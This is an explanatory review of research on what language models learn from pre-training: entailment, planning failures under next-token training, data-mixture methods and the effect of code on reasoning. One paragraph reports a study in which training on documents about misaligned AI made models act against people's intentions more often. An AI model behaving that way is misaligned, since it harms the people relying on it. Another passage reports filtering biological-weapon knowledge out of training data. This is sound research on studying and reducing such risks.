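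Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, used six existing open language models without further training. They prompted the language models with up to 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, chosen because the language models predicted them well. Most of the hidden Markov models were new designs, so the language models had probably never seen their output. The researchers could again recover belief states (R² between 0.83 and 0.99), and replacing one with an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse, which suggests that the language models were using them. The evidence was weaker for the smallest language model.

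Following an argument requires much more than tracking a hidden state. The generators in these experiments have only a few states, but a generator of the syllogisms above would need a separate state for every combination of name and nouns it had to remember. To handle arguments efficiently, a network needs some way to store the name and each noun separately, and the belief-state results don't show that networks can do this.

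### Can text probabilities reveal what follows from what?

Predicting sentences could also teach a model about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Bender and Koller argued that form alone doesn't contain meaning. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) replied that form does contain traces of meaning, because people write with purposes such as telling the truth and avoiding repetition.

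Their simplest case is a speaker who picks sentences at random from those they believe. Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat". Whenever x is true, so is y, so after saying x the speaker is exactly as likely to say y as to repeat x. "One is orange" is false in some of those situations, and is therefore less likely to come next. In general, x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y. A more realistic speaker tries to be informative and brief. For that speaker the condition becomes

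$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\$)}$$

where $ marks the end of the text. Roughly, saying y after x is as redundant as saying y twice. An erratum adds that the test can also come out positive when y nearly contradicts x.

So a perfect model of such speakers would contain the information needed to judge entailment, but counting sentences is an impractical way to get it. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting would require about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to work for four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A real model would have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen.

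Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and the Llama 2 family. On several general datasets, the models' probabilities distinguished entailed sentences from others well above chance, and models that were better at predicting text did better. But entailed sentences were more likely to come next, whereas the theory predicts they should be less likely. The predicted direction worked better for some narrower cases, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

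The probable reason is that people write more redundantly than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and Wikipedia for sentences entailed by the five before them. About 44% of the cases they examined were repetitions, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a Wikipedia passage that rules out alternatives and then states what kind of animal a fossil was. They suggest that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process, so writers are more willing to state it. If so, a model will often lower its loss by giving more probability to what follows from the premises. The test can't show whether the model does this by inference or by recognising how conclusions are typically worded.

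### What a low loss leaves open

Entailed sentences were rare in the same corpus search, making up between 0.24% of the text from Wikipedia and 1.88% of one news collection. These figures are lower bounds, and the search didn't cover mathematics or code. If one token in 1,000 is a repeated name like the one in the syllogism, binding it lowers the loss by 10 bits on that token but by only 0.01 bits per token on average. A network would gain as much by predicting every token 0.01 bits better. But even at one in 1,000, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pre-training tokens would include 5.9 billion such names.

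Models often learn shortcuts first, even when all their training text consists of derivations. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compares transformers trained on formal problems with and without intermediate steps. Those trained with the steps started learning sooner and often reached higher final accuracy. But early in training, these models gave correct answers after incorrect steps, so they had found a way to reach the answer that didn't depend on the derivation they wrote. On one task, neither kind of training led to a method that generalised.

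Further training doesn't always remove the ambiguity, because many functions fit the same text. *Position* (2024) gives the example of a language whose only strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two models can predict this language perfectly and still give different continuations for a string that starts with b, because the language contains no such string. One might still balance the letters while the other doesn't. Both have the same loss, so the outcome depends on which functions are easier for the network to learn.

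*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising next-token loss is enough to make a model's output statistically indistinguishable from its training text, so learning to predict one token at a time can capture structure over longer stretches. The theorem does not cover problems unlike any in that text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) argues that the success of written reasoning steps depends mainly on how closely the test questions match the training data. How close the match is depends on whether one compares form or wording. For example, a syllogism about wugs matches one about poodles in form but hardly at all in wording.

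### A planning task on which next-token training fails

Models can fail even on new problems of exactly the kind they trained on, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found with one task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

The task is to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a goal at the end of one of its arms. The model gets the centre, the goal and a shuffled list of links. Suppose the links are 7→12, 12→40, 7→31 and 31→5, the centre is 7 and the goal is 5. The answer is 7, 31, 5. The only hard part is choosing 31 over 12 at the first step, and the easy way to do that is to work backwards from the goal.

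During training, a model predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens in front of it, a procedure called teacher forcing. Given 31, it can predict 5 by finding the link that starts at 31, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later tokens no longer trains it to work backwards. Only predicting the first node does, and a partly correct method earns no credit on that one token. If each of five steps has ten candidate operations, only one of 100,000 combinations gives the right first node.

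The experiments support this. Transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, learned up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs with d arms, they found the right path about one time in d, no better than picking an arm at random. When the researchers started the answer with a randomly chosen node from the beginning of an arm, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

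On the star graphs, the model never learned to predict the decisive token. This failure differs from the better-known objection that small errors build up over a long answer. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has about an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens, but it has still learned to predict well, and a checker could catch its mistakes. Some next-token predictor could do the star-graph task perfectly, because the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities.

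Whether models learned the task depended heavily on the order of the text. Even small models trained from scratch solved it when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path from the goal back to the centre, because each step then has only one possible continuation. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps ordinary teacher forcing but inserts a later part of the path near the start of the answer as a subgoal, and reports success on longer planning problems.

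Changing the training objective can also help. Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct earlier tokens so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone, but this worked only on some of the easier graphs. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that, in a different graph task, predicting several tokens at once works better than next-token prediction on the harder paths, although the advantage of predicting two tokens shrinks as graphs grow. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) has the network predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports a success rate close to 100% on every star graph tested. Several multi-token methods did not succeed on all of these graphs.

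It is unclear how often ordinary text poses this problem. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) treats it as an open question whether standard models can learn the star task from ordinary teacher forcing. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) argues that even simpler tasks can cause trouble if the writer must decide on something before it appears in the text. Mathematical writing often has this order. A proof may begin by choosing a constant for reasons that become clear only in its last line, and a model could learn to predict the lines that follow without learning how to choose the constant. The choice would no longer depend on steps the model has yet to write if the author's search for the constant came first in the text, or if the model wrote out such a search before choosing.

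## How does the mix of web text, books and other sources shape a model?

Developers choose how much of each kind of text to train a model on. They can test what a source contributes with an ablation, which means training a model without that source. If the total amount of text stays the same, an ablation only compares the source with whatever replaces it. Suppose a corpus is 70% web text, 20% books and 10% code. Without the books, it becomes 87.5% web text and 12.5% code. If the model's scores then fall, the books helped more on those tests than the extra web text and code.

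### Removing one source at a time

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran a large early experiment on the Pile, an open corpus of about 800 gigabytes from 22 sources. They grouped the sources into nine categories and compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the whole corpus with nine models, each trained with a different category removed. They fine-tuned all the models on the same questions and answers, then tested them on 27 question-answering datasets.

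| Category removed | Share of the Pile | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −1.4 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2 |
| Legal | 9% | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 |
| Academic | 13% | +0.2 |
| Social | 1% | +0.4 |

Removing Common Crawl hurt performance the most, but it also removed over a quarter of the corpus. Relative to their size, books mattered about twice as much as Common Crawl. Longpre and colleagues think variety explains both results. Scores on academic questions fell by 5.9 without Common Crawl but rose by 2.2 without the academic papers, perhaps because web pages and books already cover most of the material in those questions.

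Some of the detail is probably noise, since the team could run each experiment only once. Social text is about 1% of the Pile, yet removing it lowered scores on web questions by 3.7 and raised scores on academic questions by 3.5. Longpre and colleagues also point out that the questions didn't require programming or much scientific rigour, so the tiny effect of code and mathematics is weak evidence about reasoning. The next section covers code experiments that used more demanding tests.

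### Calculating a mixture

A developer with 22 sources has to choose a proportion for each, and can't train a full-sized model on every combination. Most methods therefore start with much smaller models, called proxies.

The method in Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), *DoReMi*, gives more weight to domains on which a model still has a lot to learn. The researchers first train a 280-million-parameter reference model on the default mixture. They then train a proxy of the same size and keep comparing its loss on each domain with the reference model's loss. The difference is called the excess loss. It is high when the reference model learned to predict a domain and the proxy hasn't yet. It is low for text that no model can predict well, since both models do badly on it. If $\alpha_i$ is the weight of domain $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its excess loss, with negative values counted as zero, then each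 step changes the weight to

$$\alpha_i' = \frac{\alpha_i e^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j e^{\lambda_j}}$$

apart from a little smoothing. Two equally weighted domains with excess losses of 0.6 and 0.1 would get new weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The average weights over the whole run become the mixture for the large model.

On the Pile, this raised the share of Common Crawl text from 11% to 61% and cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 percentage points higher over five tests than one trained on the default mixture. It also predicted text from every domain better, including domains whose share had been cut. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, so more of its training can go to text that improves its predictions in every domain. But four of the five tests ask mostly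 factual questions and the fifth asks for the last word of a passage, so they don't measure whether a model trained on so few papers reasons worse about science. A larger proxy model also produced a quite different mixture, with more weight on pages linked from Reddit than on Common Crawl.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, instead used many small experiments to predict which mixture would work best. They trained 512 proxy models of a million parameters each on different random mixtures and measured each model's loss on Common Crawl text. They then fit a statistical model that predicts this loss from a mixture's proportions, applied it to a huge number of untried mixtures, and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. The method works only if mixtures that are better for tiny models are also better for large ones. When they trained 64 models of a billion parameters on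 new mixtures, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings.

The mixture clearly affected how well those 64 models performed. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, scores ranged from 18.9 to 33.5. In a separate comparison on 14 benchmarks, the RegMix mixture averaged 47.3, against 45.1 for the Pile's hand-chosen proportions. However, a model trained only on the Pile's Common Crawl text averaged 46.8, half a point less than RegMix. These results show little about reasoning, since even the best of the 64 models scored 27.7% on LogiQA, a four-option test of logical reasoning where guessing would give about 25%.

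Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a formula that is easier to interpret. For the loss on domain $i$ they propose

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\Big)$$

Here $r_j$ is the share of source $j$ in the corpus, $c_i$ is the part of the loss on domain $i$ that no change of mixture can remove, $k_i$ scales the rest, and $t_{ij}$ describes how source $j$ affects predictions on domain $i$. A lower $t_{ij}$ means the source helps more. After being fitted to 24 mixtures of code, web text and books, the formula predicted the losses for eight others with an average error of about 0.04 on code and under 0.01 on web text and books.

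Under the formula, moving a share $\delta$ of the corpus from source $m$ to source $j$ multiplies the removable part of the loss by $\exp(\delta(t_{ij} - t_{im}))$. For a given $\delta$, the effect depends only on the difference between the two sources' values of $t$. If, for example, $t$ is −2 for books and −0.5 for web text, moving 10% of the corpus from web text to books multiplies that part of the loss by $e^{-0.15}$, or 0.86. The sign of a single $t_{ij}$ has no meaning by itself, because adding the same number to every $t_{ij}$ for a domain has the same effect as changing $k_i$ when the shares add up to 1. So when Ye and colleagues report that code and mathematics conflict with prose, the result means that code and mathematics help with predicting prose less than other sources do.

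### Do small models predict large ones?

Ye and colleagues think the ranking of mixtures changes as models grow, contrary to the assumption behind RegMix that it stays the same. They therefore estimate how the loss on each mixture would fall with more parameters and more training before fitting their formula. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on their mixture reached the final loss of the default mixture with 73% as many training steps.

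Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, trained small and large models on the same mixtures to test whether small models can serve as proxies for ranking them. Rankings from proxies with at least 15 million parameters had a correlation above 0.89 with those from billion-parameter models. For proxies with 1 million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73, much lower than the 0.97 in Liu and colleagues' RegMix experiment. One possible reason is that RegMix ranked mixtures by loss on a single kind of text, while *Olmix* used an average over 52 tasks, including mathematics and code.

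There are also theoretical reasons to expect the best mixture to depend on model size. According to *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), domains share basic skills but differ in specialised ones, which compete for a model's limited capacity. A larger model should then have room for specialised material that a small one could learn only at the expense of something else. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in its formula for this reason. The coefficients in such formulas are also hard to estimate. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the inconsistent results of earlier methods to inaccurate coefficients, and re-estimates them while the model trains.

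The *Olmix* method produced the data mixture for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues used proxy models with 30 million parameters and fitted a separate formula for each benchmark task. They also capped how often the training data could repeat a source, at roughly four to seven times, because an uncapped calculation can produce a mixture that requires more text than exists. Whenever a new source arrived, they kept the existing proportions fixed and calculated only how much of the new source to add.

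For web text, the calculation greatly increased the share of pages on science, mathematics and software. A billion-parameter model trained on that mixture predicted correct answers better on average than one trained on the natural proportions, though it did slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The team also optimised separately for general questions, mathematics and code, and got a different mixture each time. A developer therefore has to decide what a model should be good at before using any of these methods to choose proportions.

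### Choosing among web pages

Two corpora with the same share of web text can contain very different pages. FineWeb-Edu, for example, is the subset of FineWeb that a classifier rated most educational. According to the FineWeb paper, training on this subset instead of ordinary FineWeb raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science. Models can score better on both tests through knowledge as well as reasoning, so the gain could come from pages that state more facts, pages that explain them better, or both.

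DCLM is another web corpus, filtered with the kind of quality classifier that the Olmo 3 team later adopted. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes another open model from the Allen Institute, found in a controlled comparison that a mixture built around DCLM beat the institute's older corpus on all three reported tests, most clearly on MMLU. The paper attributes this to how DCLM was developed, through experiments aimed at improving scores on MMLU and similar tests. The gain is real, but because MMLU guided the selection of pages, it is a poor measure of how much better they are in general.

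Longpre and colleagues used a classifier to rate web pages by their resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia and books, then compared the effects of removing pages from either end of the scale. Removing the lowest-rated 27% of pages raised the average score by 1.2, whereas removing the highest-rated 27% lowered it by 3.1. Of the four filters that removed low-rated pages, the mildest, which kept 91% of the text, raised the average by 2.5, while the strictest, which kept 46%, raised it by only 0.7. All four lowered scores on questions about books, by as much as 6.7, even though the classifier rates books very highly. Removing the highest-rated pages raised those scores by 2.1.

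Developers can also favour good pages without discarding everything else. The Olmo 3 team compared two ways to choose 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. Using several copies of the top 5% and one copy of other good pages worked better than using the top quarter once.

### What books add

Evidence on books is thin, and the few results don't agree. In the experiment on the Pile, removing books lowered the average score by 2.7 but raised scores on questions about books by 1.0. DoReMi reduced the share of Books3, the Pile's main collection of recent books, from 6.8% to 2.2%. On a different corpus, used for Google's GLaM model, the same method gave books 17%, close to the 20% that Google's researchers had chosen using benchmark results. The value of books seems to depend on what else is in the corpus and what the test measures. Copyright makes the question harder to study. Liu and colleagues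 left out five of the Pile's 22 sources, including Books3, for copyright reasons.

Books are usually recommended as training data because they are long. A detective novel may mention a key in chapter 2 that explains the murder in chapter 30, and a textbook may use a definition hundreds of pages after introducing it. Learning to predict such text should teach a model to keep track of distant information. LAMBADA tests this over short distances, using passages from novels whose last word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The passages are only a few sentences long, so success doesn't show that a model can connect chapters. In the RegMix comparison, a model trained only on web text scored 33.2 on LAMBADA, while one trained on the hand-chosen mixture, which still contained Project Gutenberg's older books, scored 29.8.

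Academic papers, like books, can supply long documents. Olmo 3 relied on a collection of academic PDFs, including 4.5 million of more than 32,000 tokens each, to extend the length of text its model can take in to about 65,000 tokens. A model can therefore learn to accept long inputs without a large book collection, but this doesn't show whether novels or textbooks teach something that papers don't. An experiment could train one model on books and another on equally long documents of other kinds, then test both on arguments whose premises lie thousands of tokens apart. None of these studies made that comparison.

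### How the text is arranged

Models also learn from how a text repeats and varies its material, whatever its subject. Chan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a label. They changed how the characters were grouped and tested the network's in-context learning, here its ability to pick up a new label from its input.

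When characters appeared evenly across the training data, the network tended to memorise their labels and failed to label new characters. When the data was "bursty", with the same character several times in one sequence, the network learned to look back for the label and could then label characters it had never seen. This fits the previous section's account of prediction, because looking back lowers the loss only if the earlier text contains useful information. Ordinary text is bursty too. A surname that is rare in the whole corpus may appear 20 times in one news story. Having many rare characters also helped the network learn to look back. Memorising and looking back often competed, but the network could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, as words are in natural language.

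In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for a cause of in-context learning in real text. They define a parallel structure as two phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template, such as "the heart pumps blood" and, a paragraph later, "the lungs absorb oxygen". They found these pairs by checking whether training a model on one phrase made it better at predicting the other. Removing parallel structures from the training data reduced in-context learning accuracy by 51%, while removing random material reduced it by 2%. The effect remained when they excluded exact repetition.

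A page of solved exercises and a list of capital cities are both full of parallel structures. To predict the next item, a model has to work out what the items have in common and apply it to a new case. This is a useful part of following an argument, although the common element may be only a word association. A calculation based only on the shares of web text, books and code doesn't account for this structure.

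### Conduct and missing knowledge

The corpus also affects how a model behaves. In the Pile experiments, the sources that helped most with answering questions also contributed most to toxic output, meaning insults, threats and obscenity. Removing books lowered the measure of toxic output by 6.2 but made the model worse at recognising toxic text. Filtering toxic pages out of C4 had the same two effects. Models also scored worse on tests about periods before or after their training data was collected, and even extensive fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

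Web pages and novels contain many stories of AI systems that deceive or harm people, and a model trained on such text might learn that this is how an AI system behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pre-training models of 6.9 billion parameters on corpora with different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against people's intentions, made misaligned behaviour noticeably more common. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

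Because Tice and colleagues controlled the corpus, their result is good evidence that descriptions of AI behaviour in training text can affect how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence about how much ordinary web text affects commercial models, which are larger and go through much more post-training. The result also makes it harder to test reasoning by asking a model what it would do. A model may choose the cooperative answer because its corpus often describes AI systems choosing it, without working through the consequences.

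Developers can also leave a subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what remained. The models knew much less about the subject, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Methods that try to suppress such knowledge after pre-training failed after far less further training.

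But the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt. The filter removed a set of facts, but the models still learned from the rest of the corpus how to read an unfamiliar technical passage and answer questions from it.

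## Does training on code improve reasoning outside programming?

Developers now include a lot of code in the training data of models that aren't mainly for programmers. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, report that its share of Meta's mixture rose from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3. Part of the reason is a common belief that code improves reasoning in general. A short Python program shows why it might:

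```python
total = 0
for price in [4, 7, 2]:
    if price > 3:
        total = total + price
print(total)
```

The program adds up the prices above 3 and prints 11. It spells out every step. `total` changes from 0 to 4 to 11, so anyone following the program has to keep track of it. The `if` line sits inside the loop and applies to each price in turn, much as a step in a proof may apply only within one case. The program also has exactly one meaning. In English, "add 2 and 3 times 4" could mean 14 or 20, but Python has fixed rules about which operation comes first. *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025), a survey, similarly credits code with structured patterns that guide logical thinking.

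However, a source file usually contains only the instructions, and the final 11 appears nowhere in this one. A model can predict the program's text well if it knows that `total` holds a number, without working out which number. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to supply the missing information with 2.6 million training samples that explain, step by step, what happens when code runs. Ordinary repositories contain little text of that kind, so researchers need experiments to find out whether plain code teaches a model to follow a changing value, and whether that skill carries over to other tasks.

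### Early evidence that code helps

Many of the best-performing models were trained on code, but Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) treat it as an open question whether the code helped them on other tasks. Those models also differed in size and in the rest of their training data.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, tried to isolate the effect of training on code. They compared PanGu, a 2.6-billion-parameter Chinese model trained on 100 gigabytes of text, with a model of the same size that they trained on similar text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python files. They also tested a text-only PanGu with 13 billion parameters.

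| Test (% correct) | Text only, 2.6B | Text and code, 2.6B | Text only, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
| Law examination | 27.0 | 28.7 | 27.0 |
| School science | 45.9 | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 | 35.5 |

The model with code did better than its text-only counterpart on all four tests, and better than the much larger model on three. But most of the gains are small. The logic scores match 8 and 9 correct answers out of 22, a difference of one question. The code was also added to the text, so the model with code had more training data, and it used a different tokenizer. When the researchers put a written explanation in the prompt, both models improved greatly, and the model with code kept a lead of 1.5 points on science and 3.3 on analogies.

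On other tests, the model trained with code did worse. It scored 1.2 and 1.6 points lower on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Ma and colleagues group these with tasks that demand less reasoning, though solving a syllogism requires the same skill. On a reading comprehension test, its score for overlap with the correct answer was 8.7, compared with 15.3 without code. Adding code only during supervised fine-tuning had mixed effects on general reasoning. The smaller model answered one more logic question correctly but scored lower on analogies.

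Aryabumi and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, training 64 models. To find the best share of code, they trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data. They measured "natural language reasoning" with 11 benchmarks that include answering questions, completing sentences, judging entailment and working out what a pronoun refers to. The model with 25% code did best, scoring 3.4% above the text-only model, a relative gain that would raise a score of 50 to 51.7. Performance held steady up to 75% code and then fell steeply, to 18.3% below the text-only model at 100%. Scores on factual knowledge fell sooner, to 3.4% below the text-only model at 25% code and 31% below it at 75%.

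The order of training mattered more than the share of code. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens of text with a little code mixed in. It scored 8.8% higher on the reasoning benchmarks than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone, despite training on less than half as much text, but it learned fewer facts. A model that began with equal parts of code and text beat the text-only model by 8.2% on reasoning and did slightly better on facts. Code also helped in mid-training, which raised the reasoning score by 3.6% when a fifth of the data was code but did not raise it when the data contained no code.

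These experiments are evidence that training on code modestly helps small models with fairly simple language tasks. Aryabumi and colleagues also cite a finding by Kim and colleagues (2024) that code helps with entity tracking, which means following changes to the things a text describes, such as which box holds the keys after someone moves them. One would expect a model to learn this skill, more than any other, from variables in code.

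### Which features of code matter?

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what makes code useful by damaging it in controlled ways. They fine-tuned open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 programming questions, with answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in ten programming languages. They trained other copies of the models on altered versions of the same answers, and ran 3,331 experiments in all. The models had already seen plenty of code in pre-training, so the results show what further code adds and may not hold for a model that has never seen any.

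They first tested whether code helped at all by comparing each original model with three copies, fine-tuned on code, on ordinary-language answers, and on half of each. One of the two copies trained with code came first on 64% of the language tasks and on 86% of the tasks in mathematics and code understanding. If all four models were equally good, one of those two would still come first half the time, so the 64% is weak evidence that code helps with language tasks, while the 86% is much stronger evidence that it helps with mathematics and code understanding.

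Waheed and colleagues then divided their alterations into two groups. "Semantic" alterations changed names, keywords or comments, such as replacing `price` with `var_4` or `if` with a nonsense word. "Structural" alterations changed the layout or form of the code, such as deleting all the spaces or rewriting the program as a flowchart. Structural alterations hurt performance more, especially on mathematics and programming.

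The results don't quite fit the idea that models learn from the logical structure of programs. Pseudocode, which keeps the loops and conditions of a program but drops the exact syntax, often worked as well as real code, and so did flowcharts. A numbered list of ordinary sentences describing the same operations in the same order generally worked worst, so explicit steps alone don't explain the benefit. Code with absurd or misleading comments often worked nearly as well as the original, which Waheed and colleagues attribute to regular surface patterns that remain in the altered code.

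The experiments also never replaced correct algorithms with incorrect ones while keeping the layout intact, which would be the most informative change. If models trained on the incorrect programs improved just as much, the benefit would come from the form of code and not from its logic.

The choice of programming language made little difference. Python tended to help most on language tasks, and Java and Rust often ranked near the top for mathematics, perhaps because they make programmers write out more detail.

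### Removing code but keeping explanations of it

Zhao and colleagues argue that code has been credited with benefits that come from other kinds of text. They removed standalone programs from their corpus of 10 trillion tokens but kept Code-NL, their category for code mixed with explanations. Their main model is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain 64 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

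The model trained with standalone code was much better at programming, but it scored 14.38% lower on average across the mathematics benchmarks than the model trained without it. The two scored about the same on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where the model with code was 0.4% higher. On harder tests, it was 22.64% lower on MATH, 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench and 71.53% lower on Minerva-Math. It was also a little over 2% lower on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense.

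These percentages are almost certainly relative changes. Zhao and colleagues plot the main model's results without listing the scores, but they do list scores for four other models, none of which got more than about 18% on Minerva-Math. A fall of 71.53 percentage points on that test is hardly possible. The listed scores also make the effect of code look smaller and less consistent:

| Model | MATH500, with / without code | OlympiadBench, with / without code | GSM8K, with / without code |
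|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 54.6 / 56.5 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 46.4 / 49.7 |
| 5 billion parameters, no experts | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 64.6 / 63.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, no experts | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 27.0 / 29.6 |

On MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, all four models did worse with code, by 3 to 7 points. On OlympiadBench all four did better with it, the reverse of the main result. When all the mathematics scores listed for each model are averaged, the versions without code lead by 0.9 to 2.1 points, or 3% to 6%. Relative changes exaggerate differences on tests where every model does badly. For example, the 32-expert model's Minerva-Math score fell from 13.6 to 9.9 with code, a drop of 3.7 points, or 27%.

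The list also seems to contain mistakes. For example, it gives the 16-expert and 32-expert models identical averages for programming, although their scores on the individual tests differ. The figure of 10 trillion tokens is the size of the corpus, and a model may not have been trained on all of it. The training details for the 16-expert model give 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each. Covering the corpus once would require sequences over 200,000 tokens long, which is very unlikely.

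Even with these problems, none of the results look like a general improvement in mathematical reasoning from standalone code. They also don't show that code damages reasoning, because some of the text that replaced the code was mathematics. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

CruxEval, one of their programming benchmarks, bears on the original argument for code because it tests whether a model can work out what a short program does with given values, which requires keeping track of variables. All four models did considerably better on it when the corpus included standalone code, and the 32-expert model's score rose from 10.6 to 24.8. Some of that gain must come simply from being able to read Python, but the models evidently also learned something about following a program's values. This did not lead to a consistent gain in mathematics.

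### Mathematics and "cognitive scaffolds"

Zhao and colleagues also tried removing mathematics from the training data. This lowered mathematical ability far more than removing code had raised it. In the 32-expert model, the GSM8K score fell from 54.6 to 25.3 and the MATH500 score from 26.4 to 7.0.

Adding mathematics to the corpus had mixed effects on programming. The main model scored 37.11% higher with it on CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, but 17.30% lower on CruxEval. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models learn methods from mathematics that are useful in programming contests, but that mathematics competes with tasks that need a blend of skills. The results from the four other models don't support this explanation, since all four did better on CruxEval with mathematics. On CodeForces, mathematics helped one of them, hurt another and made no difference to the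 remaining two.

They also propose that mathematical text helps most when it shows the structure of the reasoning, and they call such text a "cognitive scaffold". One example is the problem of finding all integers $n$ for which $n^2+n+1$ divides $n^5+n^2+1$. The solution's labelled steps first show that $n^3$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n^2+n+1$, then use this to replace $n^5$ with $n^2$, and eventually reduce the problem to whether $n^2+n+1$ divides $2n+1$.

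To find more text like this, the team trained a simple classifier to distinguish 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of loosely organised prose. They ran it on their mathematical data and used the samples it classified as code-like to replace part of the ordinary mathematics, keeping the share of mathematics unchanged. The average mathematics score rose by 17.56%, with gains of 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench. The GSM8K score fell by 6.29%, and programming scores fell by about 1%. Zhao and colleagues think that simple word problems are sometimes easier to solve in ordinary language, without formal steps.

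The classifier learned what to look for from code, so the result suggests that code-like organisation helps with difficult mathematics even when the content is mathematical. This fits Waheed and colleagues' finding that pseudocode can replace real code. But the selected samples were more than five times as long as those in a standard collection of mathematics problems, had more steps (4.4 on average, against 3.4) and used far more indentation. The classifier was extremely accurate at telling code from prose, but that doesn't show it can recognise good reasoning. A comparison with equally long mathematical texts that the classifier had rejected would have shown whether the structure mattered or just the length and detail.

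The team also compared which experts the router chose in each version of the model. Removing code from the corpus greatly changed its choices on programming questions. On mathematics questions, removing mathematics changed its choices substantially, and removing code also changed some of them. Removing the scaffolds had a smaller effect, spread thinly over many experts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that scaffolds improve reasoning without disrupting how the model divides up its work. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because expert 12 in one separately trained model may do a different job from expert 12 in another. A change in routing also doesn't establish what caused a change in the scores.

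### Why the studies disagree

Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a benefit because they defined code too broadly. They note that Aryabumi and colleagues included HTML, CSS and Markdown, the formatting languages of web pages and documentation, whose files contain a lot of ordinary explanation.

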